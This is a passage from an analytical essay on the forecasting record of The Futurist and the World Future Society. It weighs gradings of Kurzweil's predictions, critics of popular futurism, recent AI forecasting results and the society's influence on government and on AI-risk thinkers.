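Kurzweil wrote for the magazine, but people have mostly graded the forecasts in his books, chiefly *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He published his own grades in 2010, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces a shorter tally of his. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong recruited volunteers to check the 1999 book's claims about 2009, and a website for volunteers organised a second group. In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu graded a Wikipedia list of forecasts from several of Kurzweil's books, including some for years up to 2019.

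| Grader | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, in the tally from IEEE Spectrum | 108 | 94% entirely or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% entirely or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| The second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Luu | 59 | 7% correct |

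Part of the spread in scores comes from how graders divide the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed this as two forecasts. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on the passage even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

Luu was much stricter and required every part of a forecast to be right. Kurzweil had said that both neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection, would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because of the "and". But neural networks were in wide use by then, and they turned out to be the most important technology for AI. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. Luu's strict grade gives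 no credit for the most useful thing Kurzweil said.

Luu noticed that the forecasts Kurzweil got right tended to be dull. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that cochlear implants would be widely used, which required only that a slow, steady trend continue, and that there would be no global economic collapse. If most of his hits were safe forecasts and most of his misses were bold ones, then a respectable hit rate is weak evidence about the bold forecasts still to come.

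Kurzweil's own scores are the least believable, because he graded himself far more generously than either group of volunteers did and had a reputation to protect. Armstrong and colleagues later called his predictions surprisingly good and his self-assessment very inaccurate. Their judgement of his self-assessment is hard to dispute, though whether the predictions were surprisingly good depends on what one expected.

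### Is a mediocre record good enough?

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky addressed the objection that futurists are always wrong. He was then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and people often raised the objection when he argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. To test it, he asked the firm Arb Research to grade long-range forecasts from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. These were not the society's forecasts.

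Asimov got 44% of his forecasts right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, not counting ambiguous cases and near misses. On the forecasts that Arb rated difficult, Asimov and Clarke did better, with 48% and 58%, while Heinlein got one right out of 17. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and only unmanned ships would have reached Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky admitted that there was no clear benchmark for a good score. But he argued that if casual guesses by novelists came true about half the time, people should take seriously the more careful forecasts about AI.

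Luu thought Karnofsky had been too generous at every step. Luu had graded a group of well-known futurists, and the best of those with enough clear forecasts to score got 10%. Luu also counted near misses as misses. That alone doesn't refute Karnofsky's case, because Asimov still gets 35%, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 28% if every ambiguous case and near miss counts as wrong. Luu's complaint about vagueness is more damaging. Arb had given full marks to a statement that something "may well" happen and to a string of questions about computers in sport, neither of which could have turned out false.

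Karnofsky and Luu also disagreed about Kurzweil. Armstrong had repeated his exercise in 2020 with 105 forecasts for 2019, and about 12% of the volunteers' votes were "true". Karnofsky called Kurzweil's overall record something between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu pointed out that the 12% was a share of votes, not of forecasts, and that volunteers had chosen which forecasts to skip. When Luu averaged the votes for each forecast, only three of the 105 came out as "true" and 32 as clearly "false". Averaging doesn't explain that gap, because a few dissenting votes can keep a forecast out of either category equally easily.

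Their deeper disagreement was over whether modern forecasters have better methods. Karnofsky pointed to surveys of AI researchers, reports that took thousands of hours, and training in how to attach realistic probabilities to forecasts. Luu replied that a probability is only as good as the knowledge behind it. One report Karnofsky relied on put the chance of "transformative" AI this century, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, at 34% to 88%, depending largely on how much cheaper computing was assumed to become. Luu thought that assumption was more or less a guess.

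Luu is more convincing about the scores, while Karnofsky is more convincing about what follows from them. A forecaster who is right about surprising things a third of the time is unreliable, but still worth listening to if the stakes are high. The report's central estimate was a roughly even chance of transformative AI by 2055, which looks late after the progress of the past four years. That supports Karnofsky's case for paying attention to AI, but it doesn't show that the method is sound, because a guess about the price of computing can make a forecast too late as easily as too early.

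## Critics of popular futurism and the case for the society's influence

A mediocre forecasting record would matter less if the magazine had made its readers think harder about the future. The society's supporters believed it had, but its critics, some of whom knew it from the inside, were less sure.

### Claiming the hits and excusing the misses

In December 2003 the technology magazine *Wired* published "Futurism Is Dead" by Hope Cristol, who seems to have worked at *The Futurist* shortly before. Cristol complained that futurists take credit for the forecasts that come true and excuse the ones that don't, and said that specialists had replaced futurists.

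Hines conceded part of this while defending futurists. He described people who complain that nobody listened to their correct prediction but don't mention the dozens that failed. He thought futurists avoided this by making forecasts instead of predictions, but the distinction doesn't help if someone can choose afterwards which forecasts to count. When Cornish graded the magazine's first issue, he dropped 26 of its 60 statements because they were too vague, not yet due or beyond his ability to judge. He was open about this, and nobody can grade a forecast without a clear meaning. But a reader in 1967 could not have known which statements he would drop. He found only 23 of the original 60, or 38%, clearly right.

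Readers can be selective too. In a letter in the magazine's fortieth-anniversary issue, Sister Brenda Walsh, a member for about 35 years, praised its "great forecasting" on global warming and trade but did not mention the moon base forecast.

The charge about specialists is harder to answer. Three years after Cristol's article, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling gave a different explanation in *Wired*. The blog post *end of an era* (2006) quotes him as writing that "futurism itself has no future" because techniques once limited to an elite were now available to everybody. He and Cristol could both be right, because a company that wanted a forecast of computer prices could hire someone who studied computers, and a reader who wanted speculation could find it free online.

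Michael Marien's view was close to Cristol's. He founded the society's *Future Survey* and edited it for 30 years, during which it published more than 21,000 abstracts, according to Cadmus' short biography, *Marien, Michael*. Few people can have read more writing about the future. In 2010 he argued in the journal *Futures* that futures studies was not a field, a discipline or even a discourse. If so, the useful work on the future of energy or AI comes from people who study energy or AI, and a general society can only collect it. That role is consistent with Cornish's original aim of running a clearinghouse.

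### Is a useful forecast good enough?

Futurists usually reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Hines wrote that "utility still trumps accuracy", meaning that a good forecast makes people think and then act, while a correct one may go unread. Clients act on a forecast soon after they get it or not at all, so its accuracy decades later cannot change what they did. He admitted that futurists try to steer clients away from asking about their record, and that some clients politely ask again.

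The idea is older than Hines's article. The physicist Dennis Gabor, who spoke at the London chapter's first meeting in 1971, had argued in a book that predicting the future was largely impossible and that the real challenge was to invent a better one.

This is a good defence of scenarios. If a planner describes four possible futures, at least three will not happen, and it would be silly to count them as errors. The defence also works for warnings, since a forecast of a water shortage may lead a city to build a reservoir that prevents it.

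To call a forecast stimulating is a poor defence of it when it was meant as a best guess. The sponsors of Hines's project on 2025 wanted to know where to spend their research money. A company that had prepared to tow icebergs from Antarctica would not have been better off just because the forecast was stimulating. Acting on a forecast helps only if the action suits what happens, or what was likely to happen, so a forecast's usefulness depends partly on its accuracy.

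Hines also claimed that futurists are more accurate than people assume. A forecaster can be fairly accurate and still think that accuracy matters less than getting people to act, so the two claims are consistent. It becomes a problem when futurists defend their correct forecasts as accurate and their wrong ones as useful, which is very close to Cristol's complaint. They could avoid this by saying beforehand which statements are best guesses, as Hines and his co-authors did.

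The claim that the magazine was useful also needs evidence, and most of the evidence is testimony from its supporters. Charles Trudell, who worked for the US government and military for almost three decades, wrote to the magazine that he had used futures studies methods to identify and solve problems. In *That Was Now, This Is Then* (Wagner), the magazine's last editor recalls that Lester Brown's articles on a sustainable society changed where she lived and how she travelled. Neither account involves a forecast that anyone could check.

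In *Has Futurism Failed?*, Rejeski and Olson (2006), who both worked in foresight themselves, judged that half a century of systematic thinking about the future had produced unimpressive results. They reported that futurists hoped more sophisticated methods would produce better ones.

### Slaughter's attack

Slaughter's 2008 essay is the most detailed criticism of the society, and he had reasons to be annoyed with it. He was a leading advocate of critical futures studies, a rival school that examines the cultural and political assumptions behind ideas about the future. Between 2004 and 2006 he tried to persuade the society to help sell his CD-ROM, *The Knowledge Base of Futures Studies*, but it declined. Slaughter also reports that the society dropped an item he had proposed for a professional members' meeting, and that Marien's *Future Survey* was the only publication to pan both the CD-ROM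 and one of his books.

He thought *The Futurist* was shallow. He said a typical article was about the car of the future, or how nanotechnology would solve the world's problems despite having a downside. He also said that nobody could explain any serious issue in the language of "pop futurism", and that he had never met anyone enthusiastic about the magazine.

Wagner had a different idea of the magazine's purpose. She told writers to imagine their mothers as readers, and to make them understand without insulting their intelligence. One of her proudest moments was receiving a letter from an adult literacy teacher whose students were thrilled to read about important things without being talked down to. Slaughter's claim about popular language is also too sweeping. J. Storrs Hall's warning about a company run by software that its managers don't understand, for example, is popular writing about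 a serious problem. Slaughter may not have been following the magazine closely, since he called it a monthly when it came out every two months, and said he had found it unreadable for years.

His charge that the society was insular has better support. Its nine-page guide *The Art of Foresight* mentioned no work from outside the United States and used four of its pages to promote the society's own publications and services. Two members of its global advisory council told him that the position meant little or nothing. Cornish's memoir offers some counterexamples, but mostly from the early years. In December 1970, for instance, the magazine printed "Utopias of Bourgeois Futurology" by the Soviet futurist Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, an unusual choice for an American magazine during the Cold War.

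Slaughter objected to the society's neutrality on more philosophical grounds. He argued that nobody can discuss the future from a neutral position, and that by trying to avoid politics the society had accepted the assumptions of American consumer culture without examining them. Cornish had a practical reason for keeping the society neutral. In 1970 he worked for two months on a White House staff studying national goals, where someone warned him to watch his step politically. He left convinced that it is hard to think dispassionately about the future in such a place.

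Cornish wanted to keep the society out of party politics, and he largely succeeded. Slaughter had a different concern. He wanted the society to ask who benefits from a given picture of the future, which an editor can do without joining a party. In *Why Futurists Suck*, the media critic Rushkoff (1998) had made a similar point about the digital pundits of his day, calling their futurism "less predictive than it is propaganda". A magazine that prints everyone's forecasts will print some propaganda, so it matters a great deal whether it also prints objections to those forecasts.

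Slaughter thought the magazine published too little criticism of transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind with technology. He complained that such "fantasies" received very little critical attention at the society. The magazine's 2006 feature on Kurzweil is a partial answer, because Richard Eckersley used it to ask why anyone should want the future Kurzweil described, which was the kind of question Slaughter wanted. But Kurzweil had the main article, several of the other replies shared his basic outlook, and a single feature doesn't prove that the editors regularly published such criticism.

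Slaughter also acknowledged that the society had helped him. At the Toronto conference in 1980, while he was writing a doctoral thesis on futures in education, he met teachers who were already giving futures courses in schools. The society's *Bulletin* later printed the core of the thesis, which he thought almost no one else would have considered doing. At a meeting in New York in the mid-1980s, he suggested to Isaac Asimov that truly intelligent robots might seem entirely alien, unlike the robots in Asimov's fiction that could pass for human. Asimov said he might write a story about it, but Slaughter did not think he ever had.

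### What "hype" means now

Slaughter accused the society of "over-hyping" the latest technology at its conferences. Many people have said the same about AI, but recent forecasts have more often underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

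The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his conclusion favors his earlier view, but he also counts several of his own forecasts as too cautious.

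Not everyone was too cautious. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters in Todd's review correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

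"Hype" can mean a claim that turns out to be too strong, or one that is stronger than the evidence for it at the time. People who dismissed bold AI forecasts in 2025 as hype in the first sense were mostly wrong. Much popular futurism is still hype in the second sense, because a forecast can come true even if there was little evidence for it when it was made. Earl Joseph's promise that there would be no highway accidents by 1985 was hype in both senses.

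Todd's results therefore don't vindicate the dates that futurists gave in earlier decades. Those dates were too early, often by decades, however cautious people were in 2025. Someone who had promised human-level AI "within ten years" at the start of every decade from 1960 would have been wrong at least six times, even if the latest promise came true. Todd was also judging forecasts made when AI systems already existed and their test scores had been rising for years, whereas Joseph had nothing like that to work from in 1978.

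The recent surprises do support the magazine's choice of subject. Computers deserved the attention, even though Slaughter advised the society's educators to think "far, far beyond" computers and information technology. The articles themselves could have been better.

### Friends in Washington

The larger claim for the society is that it made long-range speculation respectable. That claim needs different evidence from the claims that it originated ideas or spread them. The society introduced its best-known methods, scenarios and the Delphi method, to people who would never have read a RAND report, but it did not invent them. Rejeski and Olson's Wilson Quarterly article traces both to RAND.

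The society at first relied on established institutions and people to make it respectable, because most people at the time took futurists for astrologers or science-fiction fans. Cornish was delighted to hold an early meeting at the Cosmos Club in Washington, and he recruited Glenn Seaborg to the board to improve the society's reputation. In 1973 Seaborg asked him to organise a session on the future for the next conference of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This suggests that the society had gained some standing among scientists, although Seaborg was chairing the conference and was not a neutral judge.

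The society also attracted politicians. Gerald Ford, then vice president, spoke at its energy forum in 1974. In the 1990s, Cornish was elated to see two "committed futurists", Vice President Al Gore and House Speaker Thomas Foley, sitting behind President Clinton at the State of the Union address. Newt Gingrich replaced Foley in 1995, and both he and Gore had contributed to *The Futurist*.

Evidence that Congress did anything because of the society is much harder to find. In 1976 a group of lawmakers set up the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, according to a Wilson Center document that also describes "foresight" hearings on water, ageing and small business. Gore was closely involved with the group. *Let's Avoid an 'Official' Version of the Future*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes his 1989 bill for a White House office that would report every four years on trends and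 alternative futures for the next 20 years, at a cost of $5 million a year. Congress never passed it. These efforts resemble what the society wanted, down to the word "clearinghouse", but the resemblance doesn't show who influenced whom. Interest in the future was widespread in Washington in the 1970s, and the society was both a cause and a product of it.

Gingrich is a still weaker example of the society's influence. Reason's *Future Tense* traces his sense that the whole world was changing to Alvin Toffler, whose books reached far more people than the society did. When Gingrich led the House, it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science since the 1970s and cost about $22 million a year by the end. Common Dreams (2006) emphasized the contrast between the closure and his reputation as a futurist.

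That office was also one of the society's better links to government. Joseph Coates, who taught the society's evening course on the future, went on to work there. Cornish says Coates got the job because he impressed John Gibbons, a physicist who lectured on the course. The story is probably garbled, since Gibbons did not take charge of the office until 1979, several years after Coates joined. If it is true, the society helped a capable man find work, which is a real but modest influence.

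A later example has the same weakness. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, spoke to the society in 2006 about challenges such as preparing for a pandemic, according to First Branch Forecast's *Foresight*. The agency opened its own Center for Strategic Foresight in 2018. The speech is weak evidence that the society influenced the agency, because the center opened twelve years later and people who give speeches on the future have usually thought about it already.

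### What the conferences started

The evidence is better for the society's influence on futurists themselves. The 1971 conference had a job exchange, through which General Electric hired Ralph Hamil, a part-time assistant editor at *The Futurist*. Professors who taught courses on the future met at the conference and swapped syllabuses. A group formed to share information about the field, and Marien coordinated it.

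Slaughter is the most persuasive witness to the society's influence because he was so critical of it otherwise. He wrote that many of his later projects would have been impossible without the friends and colleagues he first met through the society. He also remembered Cornish's 1977 book *The Study of the Future* as his introduction to the subject, though he soon found more substantial works.

The founders of AI safety have given no comparable testimony. Several of them, including Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, exchanged ideas in the 1990s on an email list run by the Extropians, a transhumanist group. Hanson did write for *The Futurist*, but not until 2014, when his ideas were already well developed.

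### Who cited the magazine

One rough test of the society's intellectual influence is whether early texts on the risks of advanced AI cite *The Futurist*. Three such texts appear not to: Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Vinge drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Good published this the year before Cornish founded the society, so the society cannot have originated the central idea. Vinge was also willing to cite popular magazines. His references include a short piece of his own from *Omni*, a glossy magazine of science and science fiction.

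The missing citations are good evidence that these writers did not take their arguments from the magazine, or at least did not think they had. They are much weaker evidence about whether it spread the ideas. Scholars cite the person who made an argument, and rarely the magazine where they first read about it. Citations would not show the magazine's influence on an engineer who came across thinking machines in *The Futurist* at fifteen and later joined an AI company, or on a reader who became more willing to take such talk seriously.

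In the only clear contact between the magazine and these three writers, the magazine drew on a specialist's work. Tucker interviewed Omohundro for his article on AGI, which brought Omohundro's work to general readers. Memoirs or interviews in which AI researchers recalled reading *The Futurist* when young would be better evidence of its influence than any list of references, but nobody seems to have collected them.
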